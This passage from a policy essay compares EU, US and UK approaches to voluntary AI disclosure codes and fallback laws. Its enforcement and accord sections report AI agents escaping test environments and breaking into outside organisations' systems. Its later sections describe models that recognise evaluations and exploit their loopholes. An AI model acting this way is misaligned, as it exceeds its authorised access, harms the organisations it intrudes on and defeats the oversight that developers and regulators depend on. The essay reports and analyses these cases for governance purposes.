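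Meta's refusal to sign the code does less damage than NBC's refusal to use content labels on its programmes. NBC had no duty to label, so parents got no content labels from it, whereas Meta still has to assess its models' systemic risks and report serious incidents. But Meta hasn't promised to send the AI Office a report before each release, so the AI Office would have to know when to ask for one.

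### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to remove the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The legislators reasoned that the codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval wasn't strictly necessary. Companies can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

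The Commission had never used this power for the code on AI models, so the signatories lost nothing, but the change removed a possible threat to Meta. The Act had not explained what general validity meant. On one reading, an approved code would have become the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that hadn't signed it, so the Commission could have made the code compulsory without writing new rules.

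The amending regulation keeps the fallback. It replaces paragraph 6 of Article 56 but leaves paragraph 9 unchanged, so the consolidated text still allows common rules if a code is unfinished or inadequate. Paragraph 6 now gives the assessment to the Commission, while paragraph 9 still refers to an assessment by the AI Office. This inconsistency should make little difference in practice, since the AI Office is part of the Commission.

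It is less clear whether the Commission could still use the fallback. The date of 2 August 2025 plainly applies to an unfinished code, but it may not apply to one that the AI Office later finds inadequate. It probably does not, because paragraph 6 also tells the Commission to keep evaluating whether a code meets its objectives, and these evaluations would have little point if the Commission could not act on a bad result. If so, the EU avoided a weakness of the American television law, which gave the FCC only one opportunity to judge the ratings.

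### A second code, for labelling

The Act contains another fallback in Article 50(7), for labelling AI-generated content. Companies that offer generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it, and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this. If the Commission finds a code on these duties inadequate, it may set common rules. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code but kept this fallback.

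The Commission published the labelling code on 10 June 2026. Signatories that provide generative AI have to combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Metadata records where a file came from but is easy to remove, while a watermark is part of the image or sound.

The European Commission encouraged companies to sign the labelling code by 27 July, six days before the duties began. More than 180 organisations had signed by early August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The code for AI models has far fewer signatories, mainly because far fewer companies make such models, while any company that uses generative AI may have content to label.

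Signing has similar advantages for both codes. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that authorities may reduce a signatory's fine for breaching the labelling duties, and that companies that haven't signed that code may get more requests for information. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had four more months to start marking their output, so it is too early to judge whether signatories mark output better than other companies.

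### What companies have disclosed

Companies have been slow to supply the one document the public is entitled to see, a description of their training data. In January 2026, five months after the duty began, leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions instead of naming their sources, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Hugging Face had already published detailed templates. Some commercial developers may have had a legal excuse, because they had until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

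For the first year, the AI Office couldn't fine anyone. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, calls the office's approach in that period very cooperative. Signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree how to apply the code.

On 31 July 2026, as enforcement approached, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had said publicly how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. Such an account is useful, but the company chooses which practices to describe, and outsiders would need the reports that OpenAI gives the AI Office to check them.

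The Commission also says that its rules have made companies hand over information. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to give details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* in The New Indian Express. The claim may well be true, but if most of the disclosure goes to a regulator in confidence, the public has to rely on the regulator's assessment of its quality.

### Enforcement since August 2026

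The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

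The copyright questions went to companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. So a year after the duty to publish a summary began, the AI Office had found roughly 20 companies that seemed to be ignoring both the duty and the regulator. Small developers with little to gain from cooperating would behave this way, though some may have doubted that the Act covered them.

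The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models in use. They followed serious incidents during the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Financial Express reported that both companies briefed the Commission in July. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU of its incident under the Act.

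The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had signed the code, so signing evidently didn't guarantee that the AI Office would have what it wanted after an accident. But the AI Office had the power to ask for more, a power the FDA lacked over leaflet publishers.

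A company can face a fine just for failing to answer or for giving incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. With that access, the Office could check how thorough the company's own tests were.

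Using this power may be difficult. The AI Office employs about 125 people, which Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks is nowhere near enough. Virkkunen has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate, and the AI Office sent companies guidance on outside evaluations along with its questions. Stan reports that the EU also spent months seeking access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, before getting it in June 2026. US export control orders contributed to the delay, and a fine can't make a company break its own country's law. An EU official admitted that the problem could recur.

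There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to accidents during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers extend. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

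The Commission's position is plausible for a company that already sells models in the EU, because the company's duty to manage systemic risk is hard to separate from how it tests its next model. OpenAI's notification suggests that it thought the Act might apply. But neither point settles the legal question, and a company facing a large fine would surely take it to court.

### Did the fallback produce the agreement?

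The experts published the code 23 days before 2 August 2025, which looks like the deadline effect found in laboratory bargaining experiments. But the fallback became available and the duties began on that same date, so timing alone can't show which of them mattered.

The fallback gave an individual company no reason to sign the code. A company would sign to avoid the fallback only if staying out might trigger it. Once the experts had finished an adequate code, the chance of that was close to zero, because the fallback in Article 56 doesn't depend on how many companies sign. If the fallback had been the only incentive, every company should have stayed out, but 26 signed.

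The duties explain this better. Suppose following the code costs a company 10, while designing its own method and defending it to the AI Office costs 15. The company will sign even if it is certain the Commission will never write common rules. xAI's choice fits the same reasoning. The company could compare the two costs for each chapter, and it apparently found the code the better option only for safety.

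Following the safety chapter probably took the largest developers little extra work, since most had already promised governments that they would write safety frameworks. Some may also have signed to please the Commission or to avoid standing out, and neither motive depends on the fallback.

The labelling code supports the same conclusion. Article 50(7) allows common rules if a code is inadequate but sets no deadline for having one. The Commission still published the code 53 days before the duties began. The AI Office, which had organised both processes, may simply have repeated a timetable that worked, but it didn't need a dated trigger to produce a code in time.

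The fallback may have mattered more while the experts were writing. A company that hoped to cause delays by obstructing the work risked the Commission writing the rules alone and leaving no other way to comply. The fallback may also have pushed the AI Office to finish, since a failure would have left the Commission with a difficult drafting job. It is hard to know how seriously companies took the threat, because they said little in public about common rules, and until 2030 the chairs need permission to disclose details of the drafting.

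Another part of the Act offers some evidence of how strong such a threat is by itself. The rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use in hiring, depended on technical standards that European standards bodies were supposed to write. The Act let the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards were late. The standards were late, and the specifications weren't ready either. In the July 2026 amendments, the EU postponed the duties by 16 months for some systems and one year for others.

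Companies that make high-risk systems gained time because the standards were unfinished. In July 2025, by contrast, the Commission had just refused a pause, so makers of general-purpose models had to assume that their duties would start on time with or without a code. They may be less sure of that when the AI Office revises the code, which it expects to do at least every two years.

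## AI companies' pledges in the United States and Britain

Companies that sell AI models in the EU had disclosure duties whether or not they signed the code. In the United States, the largest developers have mostly made promises to the White House, first under President Biden in 2023 and again under President Trump in 2026. Neither set of promises had a fallback, and the first also had no dates. Several states have meanwhile passed laws that directly specify what developers must disclose.

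### Eight promises without a date

Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The remaining commitments were to reward outsiders who found flaws, to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to do research on social problems.

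The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Breaking the commitments would not trigger regulation, and the White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept them.

Academics eventually checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each item. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76 percent, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

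On average, companies met 53 percent of the items. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, but those that made no audio or image models passed most of it automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

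The results for single items are more revealing:

| What the company promised | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

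Every company published capability information, which also helps to sell the product. They published safety information much less consistently. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every listed kind of risk, and only they had agreements that let a government institute examine their models directly.

These scores measure what companies published, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept a promise privately and still scored zero. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three items on model weights through public documents, so other companies could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

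The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents abuse material from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

The study can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The pattern of scores suggests a modest effect. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. The seven original signatories also did much better than the eight that joined in September 2023, though both groups had at least 15 months to publish something. The most likely explanation is that the early signatories had promised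 things they were already doing or planning.

The pledge also depended on who was president. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. Only a few said publicly that they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft, which had both scored well, declined to comment.

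### A date for publishing safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries pledged to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was supposed to explain how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to that level.

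METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing that METR counted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the pledge may have prompted the other nine companies to write theirs.

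The date seems to have mattered to some of those nine companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

This is a better result than one might expect from a promise with no penalty. Part of the reason is that anyone could check whether a company had published the document on its website. Nobody had the job of judging whether the document was any good, so the pledge in effect came with the least demanding kind of adequacy test, which was whether the document existed.

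### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed pledges in 2023, did not sign the accord.

Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

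1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls; and
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

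The companies must also make sure that their models don't hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. According to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The companies don't have to publish their audits, and the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what an audit must cover. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common testing method, although they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

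The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This is the closest the accord comes to a fallback, but it sets no date or trigger for legislation and makes no one responsible for deciding whether to legislate. It also reads more like a plan to put good practice into law than a threat to penalise companies that fall short.

The dates came two months later. On 3 December the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House then announced a timetable, which CNA (2026) reports:

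| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The first date is four weeks after the meeting, which is quick for any scheme in this field. But a company could meet every date in the table before its auditor had examined a single model. The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit and no consequence for being late.

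### Can the companies police themselves?

Supporters of the accord think its looseness is useful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that companies and government can adapt a voluntary commitment as the technology changes, whereas detailed rules might hold back innovation. An auditor could find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is hurt, and if something went wrong, the audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

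Mondaq similarly argues that, in regulation generally, a requirement for effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule about exactly how to build a model.

The best argument that the accord has some force is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to punish a company that broke its public promises. This would be a sort of fallback for individual companies, but the September text would make it hard to use. An accused company could reply that its controls were "robust" in its own judgment, and the Cato Institute itself asks who would decide. The December timetable is more useful here, since whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December is a question of fact.

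The FTC's chairman is one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, a body that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities after consulting companies and others. The chairman's role could help the FTC learn of broken promises early, or make it reluctant to discredit an agreement that the president is proud of.

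Critics mostly object to relying on the companies at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of so much trust in self-policing and expected hacking incidents to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

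Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gave an economic argument against self-policing in October. Companies that spend time on safety risk falling behind those that don't, so each has a motive to do less than it would if all had to do the same (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). The accord does nothing about this free-riding problem, because a developer that stays out loses nothing and its absence doesn't make any fallback more likely. The Cato Institute raises a milder form of the worry, asking what would happen if a new frontier lab ignored the accord. It suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care.

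The lack of published audits looks like the accord's most serious weakness as a disclosure scheme. According to PYMNTS, some of the organisations that AI models broke into over the summer never noticed. When victims miss an intrusion, the public depends on the developer to reveal it. An auditor might well find evidence of the intrusion, but under the accord auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

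Parts of an audit may have to stay private, but unlike the EU AI Office, nobody under the accord can demand more information when a report contains too little.

### What California and New York require

State legislators have acted more directly, by passing laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. State bills then focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

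Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

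The RAISE Act has much the same transparency requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Developers had already promised safety frameworks in Seoul. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on regulation that centres on publishing and following such frameworks. The Seoul pledge may have made the laws easier to pass, because the largest companies had already published frameworks and could hardly claim that writing one was impossible.

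Large developers, including some that already had frameworks, published frameworks for the California law around the time it took effect. The first public dispute came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

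The law was useful in this dispute because the group could compare the company's conduct with a published standard. But the law also leaves a lot to the company, which writes that standard and may be the only one that knows exactly what an unclear sentence was supposed to mean.

The state laws' rules on incidents also have a gap. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls. A company might not have to report that its model had broken into another company's systems if the intrusion caused no such harm and the model had not deceived its developer in this way.

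Illinois's SB 315 has the same transparency requirements as the other two laws but also makes developers hire outside auditors to check that they follow their own safety policies (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. In autumn 2026, California created a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses one question the White House accord left open.

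### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
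| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Government safety standards and limits on the growth of capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act deals most directly with disclosure. The July version would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Those developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena (2026). Representative Trahan published a revised outline in November.

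The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations.

None of these descriptions mentions a fallback. The sponsors want companies to have duties from the start. Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that no industry gets to police itself, and Schiff has rejected self-policing as insufficient. Legislators with this view have little reason to give the industry another chance to write its own scheme.

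A narrower bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would tell the FTC to set disclosure requirements for the largest models, including how companies train them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, supports federal transparency rules, but that one former FTC official expected companies to be wary of letting the FTC write them.

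Even duties that a law imposes directly take time to start. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Until those measures started, companies would have only state laws and their own pledges to follow in the United States.

The definitions could also leave gaps. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, but only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might not have counted, because it began inside such a test, with an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026)).

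The midterm elections improved the prospects for some of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes in both chambers to override a presidential veto, and AP reports that Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

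### State laws as a bargaining threat

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. AI companies have wanted this because one national rule would be simpler to follow than several different state rules. The prospect of preemption also gives them a reason to accept federal disclosure rules they might otherwise oppose.

Suppose a developer expects state laws to cost it 50 over the next few years, and a federal law would cost it 30. If the federal law replaces the state laws, the developer saves 20 and should support it. If the federal law only sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place, the developer still pays the 50, and perhaps more for the extra paperwork, so it has little financial reason to want a federal law.

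State laws therefore work a bit like a fallback, because they still apply to companies if Congress does nothing. The stricter they are, the more companies will accept from Congress in exchange for a federal law that overrides them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, told Transformer that safety advocates have "a stronger hand to play" once such laws exist. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been offering compulsory transparency in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. A federal offer without audits looked much weaker after Illinois required them.

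Weakening state laws has the opposite effect. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and, in some cases, to consider withholding federal money (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order was meant to clear the way for a single national framework, but it could have made companies less willing to accept one. If companies thought the order would cut the expected cost of state laws from 50 to 25, they would no longer accept a federal law costing 30, even one that fully overrode state laws.

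In 2026 the terms offered to AI companies became less favorable, as federal proposals came to override fewer state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, with the block lasting three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, still barred states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would override only weaker state laws, and Hashim and colleagues find that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

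A federal rule that is only a minimum protects people in states with strict laws, but it removes companies' main benefit from the bargain. Lieu has presented industry with a choice between a single federal rule and 50 state ones, and under a federal minimum companies could end up with both.

The loss may be small for the largest developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not have endorsed the Illinois bill if they had expected it to hurt them much. The strongest opposition came from trade groups, including one backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

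State laws also differ from a fallback law because companies cannot avoid them by disclosing information voluntarily. Grocers could avoid compulsory rules by putting up posters, but an AI developer that publishes excellent safety reports must still obey SB 53. A fallback law would give companies a reason to agree a scheme, whereas state laws give them a reason to lobby Congress.

### Britain's copyright talks

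In Britain, a dispute over training data has followed much the same course as the one over file sharing. In 2023 the government asked its Intellectual Property Office to bring AI companies and rights holders together to write a voluntary code on copyright. Rights holders wanted to be paid and to know which of their works companies had used to train models. In February 2024 the government announced that the group would not be able to agree an effective code.

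The talks had no fallback, and failure hurt rights holders more than AI companies. The companies could go on training models, often outside Britain, while rights holders couldn't easily sue over copying they couldn't see. The companies therefore had little reason to make concessions.

In April 2024 the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked the government to set measurable objectives and a firm deadline for further talks, after which ministers would legislate. This would have been a political threat rather than a fallback law, because no law would have been in place to take effect at the deadline.

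Ministers did not set such a deadline. In December 2024 a new government proposed letting companies train on copyright works unless the owner had opted out, along with more transparency about training material. Many artists and publishers objected. In 2025 the House of Lords voted several times to add a transparency duty to a data bill, and the Commons removed it each time.

The compromise, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, gave ministers nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, including how developers should disclose their use of copyright works. When the report came out in March 2026, the government no longer favoured the opt-out. The Act imposed no duty on AI companies whether ministers met the deadline, as they did, or missed it.

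## Would a fallback law suit frontier AI?

Neither the White House accord nor Britain's copyright talks had a fallback, so companies risked little by failing to deliver. A fallback would help only if there are few enough firms to reach agreement, the test of an adequate scheme is measurable, and an authority is able to judge the scheme and write rules. The fallback must also stay relevant as models change and apply to companies that refuse to join the scheme.

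Frontier AI has few developers, but it meets the other conditions for a fallback law only in part. Such a law works best for information that outsiders can check, such as a published safety framework, although a legislature could also require that directly. It works worst for information about the quality of a company's testing.

### A small industry that disagrees

A leading AI developer has less reason to free-ride than a small grocer had, because it can't assume that nobody will notice if it stays out of a scheme. Six companies signed the accord, and 21 had signed the whole EU code by September 2026. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. By contrast, the American chemical programme had 401 individual sponsors, and the grocery surveys alone covered 2,000 shops.

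Even a small group can be hard to unite. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI accepted only one chapter of it. If a scheme needed every company's consent, either could hold out for weaker terms.

A legislature can avoid this by applying the fallback to each company separately. Any group of developers could write a scheme, and the state's rules would bind every developer that didn't join. This approach suits disclosure because the public learns nothing about one company's model from another company's safety report. The law would also need no participation threshold.

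### What a judge can check

| Information | Who should receive it | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Whether it exists and covers the listed risks | Whether the company follows it |
| Incident reports | The authority, with a public summary | Whether they arrived on time and contain the required facts | Whether the company left any out |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The authority | Whether they match the raw records | Whether a better test would have found more |
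| Quality of the tests | The authority and outside evaluators | Hours spent, methods used and access to the model | Whether the effort was good enough |

Detailed results on dangerous capabilities may have to stay with the government, as they mostly do in the EU. The public could still learn which dangers the company tested for, who did the testing and whether the authority was satisfied.

An authority can investigate an incident that a company reports, but it may never hear of one that the company doesn't report. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with training data. Researchers have some methods for testing whether a model learned from the sources its developer listed. Finding out whether the list is complete is much harder, because they need to know which missing sources to look for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend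 protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a legal safe harbour, which would provide information from people other than the developer.

A legislature also has to decide what the disclosed information is for. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between a law's goal and the disclosures it requires. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. But someone who wants to know whether a model learned from their web page needs a way to search the data. A voluntary scheme could pass an adequacy test based on summaries without helping that person.

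Germany used a numerical test in its supply chain policy. In 2016 the government set a target that by 2020 at least half of companies with more than 500 employees should have procedures for preventing human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. If fewer did, it would consider legislating, and in 2018 the governing parties promised a law. Only 13 to 17 percent complied in 2020, according to the Federal Foreign Office's *Monitoring of the status of implementation of the human rights due diligence* (2020). Parliament passed a supply chain law in 2021, which took effect in 2023. But in September 2025 the economics ministry told the regulator to pursue only serious violations, and in November the online form for companies' compulsory annual reports went out of service, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026).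 Parliament did not debate abolishing those reports until January 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenum berät über Vorlagen zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2026). In July the coalition agreed to limit the law to companies with at least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, a total of 150 companies according to the headline of van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026).

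The German target worked well as a trigger because compliance was so far below half that companies couldn't credibly claim success. DW reported that a preliminary survey had put compliance at 22 percent. But the ministries still had to agree on how to score it, which delayed the 2019 survey by about three months. They also kept the criteria secret until the surveys were over so that companies couldn't tailor their answers.

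An AI law could set numerical targets for things an authority can count, such as the share of new models that had a risk report before release. It could also allow some secrecy, as in the German case. Developers need to know in advance what they must disclose, but an authority could keep some of its test questions secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them.

### Models that recognise tests

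Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A company could therefore run a test honestly and publish the full result, yet still mislead itself and everyone else. The chemical programme didn't have this problem, because a solvent's toxicity doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

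Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure loses its value as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is hard to examine because its maker treats its method as a trade secret, so forcing disclosure would largely solve the problem. But if a frontier model changes its behaviour when it detects a test, even access to its weights and training logs may not reveal how it will behave in use.

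Rost's evidence is limited to six systems of oversight, with Rost as the only rater, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The study also does not show whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because the models are so capable or because the institutions are new and voluntary.

The argument is a good reason to distrust a reassuring test score, but disclosure can still be useful. A developer can report how realistic its tests were, whether the model showed signs of recognising them, and whether its behaviour changed when testers made them more realistic. This information would help a judge decide how much weight to give the score, so an adequacy test should cover the conditions of each test as well as the result. But no fallback can make companies disclose a reliable test if nobody yet knows how to run one.

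### Who would judge the schemes

The United States has no regulator for frontier AI, and the EU's AI Office may have too few staff. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the shortage of expertise in government a "technical deficit". Legislators and officials struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough, so almost all governments that have tried to regulate AI have relied on outside standards bodies. An automatic fallback would spare a regulator from drafting rules in a hurry, but somebody would still have to decide whether each disclosure scheme was adequate.

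A regulator also needs to fill its posts and keep those staff working on enforcement. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported in August 2026 that the German regulator's supply chain unit had filled 83 of its 101 planned posts, and that only 38 people were checking supply chains. In an internal letter, the economics ministry had welcomed the use of the unit's staff for other work. The law was still in force, and parliament had not voted to weaken it.

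An AI regulator would be even more vulnerable, because the people who can evaluate frontier models can also work for the companies that make them. A legislature could fund the regulator with a fee on developers and let it hire outside evaluators. The legislature should also write the fallback law so that an understaffed regulator can't approve a scheme by doing nothing.

### Rules for a moving target

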